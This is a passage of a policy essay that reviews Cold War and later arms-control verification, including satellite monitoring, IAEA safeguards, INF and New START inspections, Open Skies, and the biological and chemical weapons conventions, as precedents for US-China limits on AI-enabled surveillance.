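Washington and Moscow protected some of their surveillance of each other because it let each check the other's launchers without admitting inspectors to its own bases, and gave each less reason to build weapons against an imagined threat. They left agents, bugging and codebreaking unprotected, but did not restrict any form of spying. For the United States and China, this is a precedent for promising not to interfere with certain sensors, but a poor one for promising to reduce surveillance.

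The protection worked less well for signals than for pictures. During test flights, a missile transmits data on its performance, called telemetry, which the other side can use to estimate the missile's accuracy and the weight it carries. The agreements did not limit accuracy. The Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry in the mid-1970s, after learning through espionage how much American satellites could collect. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified by the United States, allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, and the two sides then argued over what "impeded" meant. Encrypting a signal cost far less than disguising a missile field, which was also unreliable. Modern surveillance systems mostly handle data, which their owners have good reasons to encrypt even when they are not cheating.

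### A teleprinter and a safe distance

The two governments also made agreements that did not limit weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Khrushchev and Kennedy took hours to transmit, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct link, soon called the hotline, which was a pair of teleprinter circuits rather than a red telephone. It encrypted messages with random keys that each sender used only once, so neither country had to reveal its better codes to the other. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the USS *Liberty*, a spy ship that Israel had attacked by mistake, were on a rescue mission.

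The Incidents at Sea agreement, signed the day before the ABM Treaty, dealt with surveillance directly. American and Soviet warships routinely shadowed each other, sometimes so closely that they collided. The destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. The agreement allowed shadowing to continue but required the watching ship to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. It also barred each side's ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other's. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused.

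Naval officers from the two countries met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The rules were easy to accept because neither government had to reveal secrets and a ship's crew could see whether the other ship had kept its distance. But they dealt only with the danger of collision and did not reduce spying.

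### Why it worked for missile silos

The SALT negotiators chose to count launchers partly because satellites could see them. A missile silo is a large hole that takes many months to dig and cannot be moved, and a missile submarine spends a long time in a known shipyard. The Interim Agreement froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. It did not limit the warheads inside the missiles, which neither country could count from space. In the years that followed, both countries put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed frozen.

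Rough parity also mattered. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union was determined to get it. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more missile launchers and the United States had more bombers and warheads, but each could destroy the other. A small hidden violation would not have changed that, so both could accept imperfect monitoring. Both also had satellites, so promising not to interfere with each other's was a fair exchange.

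AI-enabled surveillance lacks most of these features. A satellite can photograph a data centre and perhaps help estimate its power supply, but it cannot show whether the servers are matching faces or processing insurance claims. Counting cameras would reveal little about what a government does with the pictures. An inspector who reached the site of a suspected underground nuclear test could establish whether it had been an earthquake. Inspecting a facial recognition system is less conclusive, because the same system may be able to find missing children or protesters, depending on the list of faces it is given.

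The superpowers' interest in limiting missiles also differed from any interest the US and China have in limiting surveillance. Each superpower feared the other's missiles and gained from knowing how many there were, whereas a state has no such reason to fear or count a rival's domestic cameras. The ABM Treaty also barred the parties from supplying missile-defence systems or their blueprints to other states. An ally with missile defences could have helped one side evade the treaty and weakened the other's deterrent, a threat that camera networks sold abroad do not pose.

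## Inspectors on site, and the loss of the nuclear treaties, 1968 to 2026

Washington and Moscow kept each other's inspectors out of their missile bases until 1988, though they had by then spent nearly twenty years persuading other countries to let inspectors in. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which they and Britain signed on 1 July 1968, allowed the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons but required them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna check their civilian nuclear industries. China and France joined only in 1992.

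### How safeguards account for plutonium and uranium

The IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, begin with a declaration. A state tells the agency how much nuclear material it has and where, and supplies the design of each plant so that inspectors can work out where someone might remove material. Plant operators keep accounts for each area, and the government sends them to Vienna. At the end of each period the operator measures what is there and compares it with the books:

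*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock*

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180, it should have 520. If the operator finds only 517, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. The plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, someone may have taken it, or the measurements may be slightly off.

The agency judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium in which that isotope makes up at least 20 percent). The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so some physicists think the threshold is too high. The agency aims to notice within about a month if a significant quantity of separated plutonium or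 highly enriched uranium goes missing, because a state could turn either into bomb parts in weeks.

Between visits, numbered seals on containers and cameras over storage areas show whether anyone has moved the material. Inspectors check the seals, review the footage, count and weigh items, and take radiation readings or samples to confirm that the contents of a container match the records. Seals and cameras matter most at large plants, where accounting alone is too imprecise. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

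Nuclear safeguards depend on plutonium and enriched uranium being hard to make, easy to detect at close range, and impossible to copy. But someone can copy surveillance data, such as a database of faces, without removing the original, so an inventory would not reveal the copying. Proposals for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency therefore tend to rely on counting chips instead.

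### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and in the 1980s inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the same site and at plants the government had never declared. Their main method separated the isotopes with large electromagnets. The United States had given up this method after the Second World War as too expensive, and few people were looking for it.

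After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to reveal and surrender its nuclear weapons programme. That June, inspectors photographed lorries taking parts for the electromagnets out of a military camp near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over their heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work the following month. It later admitted that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had also begun a crash effort to make a bomb from the declared reactor fuel that the agency was checking.

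The accounts had been accurate, but they covered only what Iraq had chosen to declare. In May 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a model Additional Protocol to close the gap. A state that adopts it must also report its uranium mines, its manufacture of centrifuge parts, its relevant research, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can wipe surfaces with cloths and test the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away. Under the protocol's managed access rules, a host can cover equipment or switch off screens that would reveal commercial secrets.

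More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and the nuclear powers accepted only limited versions. The American version lets Washington exclude any place on national security grounds. China's mainly covers its nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons. Inspectors could search Iraq in 1991 because it had just lost a war. The United States and China would have to agree to such searches, because nobody could impose them.

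### Counting missiles at the factory gate

The first treaty under which the superpowers inspected each other began in November 1981, when Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded President Reagan to propose a ban on all intermediate-range missiles. The proposal's American backers may not have expected Moscow to accept it, but Mikhail Gorbachev did six years later. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, a paper for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, treats the offer as a case of a hawkish administration that needed to appear to pursue arms control so that Congress would pay for new weapons.

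The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the end of May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 of these missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, for a total of 2,692, while the other side's inspectors watched. A total ban made the inspectors' job easier because a single banned missile anywhere was a violation, and there was no permitted number to agree on.

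The treaty allowed the Soviet SS-25 missile, but its first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, and the same factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, assembled both. So up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant and watched its gate around the clock. They could measure any vehicle large enough to hold an SS-20, and they used an X-ray machine to check the size of missiles inside closed containers. Soviet monitors did a similar job outside a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. The monitoring ran for thirteen years and ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

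START I, signed in 1991, cut long-range missiles and bombers, and New START replaced it in 2011. Under all three treaties, each side told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors checked a sample. The inspectors mostly used simple methods such as counting and measuring length, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). They visited only declared facilities, so finding secret ones depended on satellites and, presumably, spies. START I also addressed the old dispute over encrypted missile-test signals by largely banning the encryption and requiring each side to hand over recordings of its tests.

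New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year they exchanged full lists of their forces, with a unique identifying number for every missile and bomber. Between exchanges, they notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only undeployed ones. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

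On a typical visit to a missile base, the inspectors arrived at short notice and named the base they wanted to see. The host stopped moving missiles there and told them how many warheads each one carried. The inspectors picked a missile, and a crew took off its nose cone and showed them the front end with a cover over each warhead. The covers let the inspectors count the warheads without learning how they worked. If the host claimed that one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

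The treaties never controlled the warheads themselves very closely. The INF Treaty let each side remove the warhead before destroying a missile, and New START counted a bomber as one warhead however many bombs it could carry. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains that negotiators concentrated on missiles and bombers because they are fairly easy to observe, whereas checking warheads required more intrusive inspection than the nuclear powers would accept.

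Computer code is even harder to limit, because it can gather intelligence, spread propaganda or attack a power grid. Perkovich thinks nobody can verifiably limit the ability to attack an opponent's command systems by computer. At most, states could agree to leave certain targets alone or to keep their malicious software from spreading.

### Overflights by agreement

The Open Skies Treaty of March 1992 revived the proposal that Khrushchev had rejected in 1955. It is the closest precedent here for an agreement about surveillance itself. More than thirty states, from Canada to Russia, let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their whole territory, including military bases. Each state had a yearly quota of flights to make and to receive, and the United States and Russia (which shared its quota with Belarus) each had to accept up to 42. The observing state gave 72 hours' notice. Officers of the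 observed state rode on the aircraft, and that state could insist on supplying the aircraft.

The treaty limited cameras on the flights to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. The limit was 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and 3 metres for radar. The equipment had to be of a kind that every party could buy, and technicians from other parties inspected it on the ground before it could be used. The observed state received a copy of the images, and any other party could buy one, which was valuable to small countries without satellites.

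Regular flights began when the treaty entered into force in 2002, and the parties made more than 1,500 of them. Russia later restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, and along its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States responded with its own restrictions and left the treaty in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining parties for written guarantees that they would not pass their images to the United States. It did not get satisfactory guarantees and left in December 2021. Image sharing had been one of the treaty's attractions, but it became a problem once a NATO member was outside the treaty.

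The sensor limits show that states can agree on how closely to watch one another, at least from a marked aircraft with the host's officers on board. They did not reduce surveillance overall, because the United States and Russia kept their satellites, which took sharper pictures. Technicians could check that a camera met the limits by photographing a target on the ground, because a camera's resolution, unlike software, is a physical property.

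### How the inspected treaties ended

Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on arms-control agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, while Russia was complying with it, to build defences against countries such as North Korea. The INF Treaty ended through a combination of cheating and withdrawal. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a banned missile, later identified as the 9M729. Inspections had ended thirteen years earlier, and the American case rested on intelligence that Washington mostly kept secret. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container and said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres, just under the limit, but looking at the container could not establish the range. The United States left the treaty that August. Perkovich accepts that Russia cheated but adds that Moscow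 may have felt that the balance of forces had shifted against it since 1987.

China was also part of the reason. Most of its missiles had ranges that the INF Treaty prohibited for the United States and Russia, and American officials complained that the United States was observing a limit that did not apply to its main rival in Asia.

New START broke down more slowly. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) recounts. In February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not allow American inspectors at Russian nuclear sites while relations were so hostile. Moscow said it would stay within the numerical limits. The United States responded that year by withholding its own data. For its last three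 years, therefore, the treaty still had two caps, but each side could check the other's compliance only from outside.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after New START expired if Washington did the same. Trump called it a good idea but never accepted, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. The next day, responding to a report that the two sides had discussed informally observing the limits for at least another six months, the Kremlin's spokesman said any extension would have to be formal. According to a Reuters report carried by the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg (*Reuters: US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva*), Russia considered both parties free of their obligations but would conditionally stay within the caps. The United States can still count silos and submarines by satellite, but without inspections or exchanged lists it will be less sure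 how many warheads the missiles carry.

No treaty had replaced New START by December 2026. The US and Russian armed forces agreed in February to reopen a high-level channel that had been closed since 2021. *From declaration to feasibility*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that they also still carry out several Cold War measures to reduce nuclear risk, including advance notice of missile launches and round-the-clock crisis centres. These measures do not limit the size of either arsenal. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball blames Trump for letting the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate a successor. Kimball leads a group that campaigns for such treaties, but the treaty's lapse without a successor is not in dispute.

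A wider count of agreements shows the same decline. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, Sweden. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Oversight of the others ranged from consultation through self-reporting to what the paper calls verified compliance. The paper counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

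These figures need caution. The count came from a two-day research event in April 2026, and it lists SALT among the treaties with independent inspection, although the SALT agreements admitted no inspectors. INF and START used inspectors supplied by the parties. A separate analysis of 31 agreements by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) distinguishes inspection by the parties from inspection by outsiders. The zero for the 2000s is also surprising, since the 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires its members to accept IAEA safeguards and the Additional Protocol. Papers describing the database were still forthcoming or under review, according to the centre's page *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. The general direction is probably right, given what happened to INF, Open Skies and New START, but the exact numbers are provisional.

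Tefera and colleagues attribute the good years of arms control to mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability. The history supports vulnerability as an explanation better than it supports trust. The two sides had little trust in each other when they reached the 1972 agreements, which is partly why the negotiators relied on satellites for verification. On-site inspections began once Gorbachev wanted better relations and lower defence spending, and they ended when relations collapsed.

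### China's case for staying out

China was never a party to any of the treaties between Washington and Moscow. No inspector from either China or the United States has counted the other country's missiles under an agreement between the two governments. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other by satellite under treaty for at least sixteen years before they admitted inspectors. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that China has barely any agreements with Washington even on reducing nuclear risk.

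Beijing mainly argues that the arsenals are unequal. *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, from the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, cites November 2026 figures of about 600 warheads for China, 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia. Chinese officials say the two larger powers have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first. A freeze at present levels would fix China at about a sixth of the American stockpile, a far worse ratio than the six to ten that Japanese officers resented in 1930. The argument weakens as China's arsenal grows from roughly 200 warheads in 2020 to the more than 1,000 that the Pentagon expects by 2030.

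Portal Obronny also presents a harder objection, about secrecy. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its smaller force must be able to survive an attack and hit back. A list of where the missiles are would help an enemy destroy them. On this view, China resists data exchanges because of its doctrine, and a better offer would not change that. Britain refused inspectors in 1932 on similar grounds, because it was weaker than it looked. The objection still applies to mobile launchers and submarines, but it is less convincing for missiles in fixed silos, since American researchers found more than two hundred new Chinese silos in commercial satellite pictures in 2021.

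American missile defences make the problem worse, because interceptors could stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly condemned Golden Dome, Trump's plan for a national missile shield, saying it undermined the balance between offence and defence. Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers* summarises their statement.

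Numerical limits are also a problem for Washington. Perkovich explains that American officials want to deter Russia and China at the same time, while Russia and China each need to deter only the United States and its allies. If all three accepted New START's cap of 1,550 deployed warheads, Russia and China together would have 3,100. If the United States could match their combined total, Russia and China would each have to accept half as many warheads as the United States.

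American and Chinese officials met in November 2023 for what Beijing called consultations on arms control, and the Americans pressed for more openness about China's forces. China suspended the talks in July 2024 because the United States was selling arms to Taiwan. A Chinese white paper in 2025 acknowledged an interest in reducing nuclear risks, but proposed that the five NPT nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. No one can verify such a promise in advance, because the same missiles can be used for a first strike or for retaliation.

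In February 2026 American officials accused China of secret nuclear tests. China denied it and again refused to join arms-control negotiations while its arsenal was so much smaller, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). Officials from the two countries met quietly during the year to discuss the accusation. In October, reports appeared of informal talks about visits to each other's nuclear laboratories and test sites. China denied that any such talks had taken place, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China*.

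On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping received Trump and Putin in Shenzhen for the three leaders' first summit together. The last of the four points in their declaration, which the Global Times' *Full text* (2026) reproduces, deals with nuclear weapons. The leaders agreed once more that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one, and they promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They gave no date, ceiling or method of verification. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Before the summit Trump had said that he was open to inspections in all three countries. The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* reports that he told Reuters after the summit that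 limits would be "very hard" to negotiate.

China's position may have moved slightly, but the evidence is thin. Xi's published remarks left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that as far as he understood, China's position had not changed, and that he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon (Interfax, *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*). The five NPT nuclear powers have held their own dialogue since 2010, but Kimball says it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

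Advance notice of missile launches looks like the easiest next step. China already has such an agreement with Russia, and it voluntarily warned the United States before long-range missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations also raises the more ambitious possibility of a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each of the three countries. China would be unlikely to reach that number even if it filled all its launchers, so the limit would barely constrain it. But the think tank warns that the limit could prove unstable without formal verification, which would again depend on what China is willing to show.

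## Biological and chemical weapons: one treaty without inspection and one with it, 1972 to 2026

China has opened its chemical plants to international inspectors hundreds of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993, though it has never let American inspectors count its missiles. The United States and Russia are also among the CWC's 193 members, and all three countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which has no inspectors. Biological and chemical weapons draw on the same science and equipment as vaccines and pesticides, so both treaties had to deal with a dual-use problem much like the one surveillance software presents.

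### A ban defined by purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 left states free to make and store germ weapons. President Nixon gave up the American ones in 1969, partly because his advisers thought them of little military use, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) followed in April 1972. Under the BWC, a member may not develop, make or keep any biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that it cannot justify by a peaceful purpose, such as testing a vaccine. The treaty does not list forbidden germs.

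Lawyers and diplomats call this rule the general-purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a report from the treaty's meetings in Geneva, explains that it extends the ban to materials well beyond what people would normally call weapons, including germs that nobody has discovered yet. The CWC has the same kind of rule. Under the text published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections), any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds "types and quantities" consistent with that purpose.

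The drawback of a ban based on purpose is that purpose cannot be observed directly. Quantities offer some evidence, since a laboratory testing vaccines may need a few grams of anthrax but not a tonne. But the BWC does not provide for checking even quantities, and it requires no declarations. When Britain proposed a germ-weapons treaty in 1968, it said that verification was not technically possible. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself.

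### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the BWC and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. From 1973, much of it operated under Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make civilian medicines. By some estimates, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, said that its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax powder in ten months of war. He is the main source for that figure, but the American teams who later helped dismantle the plant found ten 20,000-litre fermenters there.

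Other governments got one strong hint of a Soviet biological weapons program in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the treaty gave no one the right to inspect the site.

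Defectors helped expose the Soviet programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that seemed useful only for weapons work, but their hosts offered innocent explanations. In 1992 Alibek left for the United States and Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) treats the case as evidence against relying on states to report on themselves. The case also shows the limits of visits, because the experts knew what they were looking for and still could not prove it on the spot.

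### Why the protocol talks failed

Partly because of these revelations, BWC members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By the spring of 2001 they had a draft of more than 200 pages. Under it, states would declare their biodefence laboratories (which study protection against germ weapons), their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors would make a limited number of visits to declared sites, many of them chosen at random, and could investigate suspected violations anywhere.

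The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 and said no amendment could fix it. American drug companies had feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets. A firm's most valuable possession may be the strain of microbe it uses and the conditions for growing it, and a swab from a vat can pick up living cells that a competitor could multiply. British officials had run a practice inspection at a pharmaceutical pilot plant in the early 1990s and thought such risks were manageable, but the American industry was not persuaded.

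Biodefence raised a more awkward problem for inspections and declarations. In September 2001 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts on open sale, to find out whether terrorists could do it unnoticed, and that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials considered both projects lawful because they were defensive. An inspector would have struggled to tell them from violations, and a full declaration would have revealed to adversaries which weaknesses worried the US government.

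American officials also doubted that inspection would catch anyone, since a country that cheated would leave its secret plant off the list. Wasil and colleagues mention only the concern about proprietary information, but the doubt about detection looks stronger. The Nevada factory gave that doubt some support, because outsiders apparently did not notice the factory until journalists wrote about it. Other governments also disliked parts of the draft, but none was ready to block it openly.

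### The talks in 2026

The members tried again in 2022, when they set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. By the end of August 2026 delegates had settled 93.5 percent of the group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates their progress because it includes wording they have accepted only informally. The group also works by consensus, so no paragraph binds anyone until the delegates accept the whole report. Only one week of talks remained, on 7–11 December.

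Delegations have mostly agreed to continue discussing verification. A review conference in 2027 would create a further group on compliance and verification, which might meet for 20 days a year. In February the United States wanted that group to consider only the articles that ban biological weapons and require states to get rid of them, while other delegations wanted it to cover the treaty's promises of scientific cooperation as well. In August American delegates questioned a reference to "legally-binding" measures. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that controls on exports of biological materials remained deeply contested.

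President Trump surprised these negotiators in September 2025 by promising the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) advises them to use the political opening and worry less about the details. But the details matter. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* (Georgetown Security Studies Review) points out that software could help members compare and interpret information, but it cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to.

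Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared in the 1970s, and CBW Events attributes much of this to the treaty. The weapons' defects also played a part, since an epidemic can spread to the army that started it. It is hard to say how many states are cheating now. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* describes Russia and North Korea as known to have offensive programmes. Both deny it, and the treaty provides no way to check.

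### How the chemical treaty checks industry

The CWC also defines its ban by purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals, called schedules, that give inspectors a starting point. The schedules rank chemicals by how much risk they pose to the treaty's aims and how much civilian industry uses them. They do not define what is illegal, so a state that fills shells with an unlisted poison still breaks the treaty.

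| Group | Examples | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that exposes a site to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, few peaceful uses | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Over 100 grams made at one facility | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2, modest civilian use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Over 1 tonne for most chemicals | Over 10 tonnes for most chemicals |
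| Schedule 3, large civilian use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Over 30 tonnes made | Over 200 tonnes made |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | Over 200 tonnes made, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes made |

No state may hold more than a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals. For the other groups, companies report each year to a national authority, which passes the figures to the OPCW in The Hague. The OPCW then picks sites to visit, giving 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five days for the two lower groups. According to UK government guidance for companies (2016), the aim is to verify that the declaration is accurate and that the plant's activities match it. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with what the company declared, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They may also take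 samples.

The OPCW carries out about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year, and roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average site about once every twenty years, although they visit the more sensitive ones far more often. Routine inspections therefore deter misuse of declared plants without monitoring them closely, and they don't cover undeclared plants.

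The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection at any place in another member's territory. The OPCW's 41-state executive council can block a frivolous request, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state cannot refuse, and it may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the team lands. It must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country, but it can take up to 108 hours to let them in. While they wait, the inspectors watch the exits and can check departing vehicles. Once inside, they have 84 hours to complete the inspection.

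The inspection then proceeds under managed access, which lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. The host can also ask the inspectors to enter a random sample of rooms instead of all of them, and to set their instruments to report only whether a listed chemical is present. If it limits access in these ways, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question by other means. A separate annex protects confidential information and, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, is as legally binding as the treaty's articles.

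No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. One that did would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused government could claim that they had cleared it. The accused might also demand an inspection in return. Congress weakened the American commitment further in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. A strict reading of the treaty allows neither restriction, and Washington can hardly expect other governments to accept more intrusive inspections than it accepts itself.

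### Stockpiles, Syria and the poisonings

The CWC's greatest success has been the destruction of declared weapons. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. According to *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), these countries had to destroy their stockpiles within ten years of the treaty taking effect in 1997, with one possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, and inspectors confirmed the destruction throughout. Japan is still recovering and destroying shells that its army abandoned in China in the 1940s.

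Syria's case shows how much the Chemical Weapons Convention depended on honest declarations. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people and the United States threatened air strikes. Bashar al-Assad's government gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. It declared weapons at 26 locations. The OPCW came to suspect about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

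Meanwhile the attacks continued, often with chlorine. The treaty's schedules do not list chlorine, because waterworks and factories everywhere use it. The attacks were violations only because the treaty also bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. In June 2018 OPCW members voted to let the organisation identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria, after Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation that had been doing so. In April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first penalty of its kind. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that China and Russia voted against.

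Inspectors had established that Assad's declaration was false but could not make him correct it, and they gained access to the hidden sites only after the rebel victory in December 2024. Under the new government they have a permanent presence in Syria, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026), and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that they had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Members restored Syria's vote in July. In August the authorities destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction there since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

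Russia has been even harder to punish. Britain holds it responsible for the 2018 attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, which led to the death of a bystander, Dawn Sturgess. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* also blames Russia for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with Novichok in 2020, and says it is highly likely that Russia used the toxin epibatidine on him in 2024. Russia denies all of this. OPCW laboratories confirmed the type of poison used in Salisbury, and in 2019 the members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1. The treaty had already banned these agents as weapons, but its schedules had not listed them.

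The consequences for Russia have mostly come from outside the treaty. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports. Russia still votes in the OPCW, but that November it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the executive council. It received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to Interfax.

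### Chemical plants and fermenters

Chemical companies helped design the inspections they would face. American firms advised the negotiators and hosted trial inspections before 1993, from which they learned what they could keep hidden. American exporters also stood to lose customers if the Senate rejected the CWC, because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. They lobbied for it in 1997. The BWC protocol offered drug companies no comparable commercial benefit.

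Chemical and biological weapons also differ in the physical evidence they leave. A militarily useful stock of nerve agent weighs many tonnes. Making it takes corrosion-resistant equipment and large amounts of particular phosphorus compounds, so an inspector can compare what a plant bought with what it sold. Sarin also breaks down into compounds that industry rarely produces and that can stay in soil for years.

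A tiny sample multiplies in a fermenter within days, so a state can grow biological weapons when it wants them instead of keeping a large stockpile. The same fermenter can make vaccine one month and anthrax the next, and steam kills its contents within hours, though traces of DNA may survive. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, recalls that early efforts to restrict biological weapons considered controls on breweries, because brewing equipment can be used to make such weapons.

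### The same camera, lawful and unlawful

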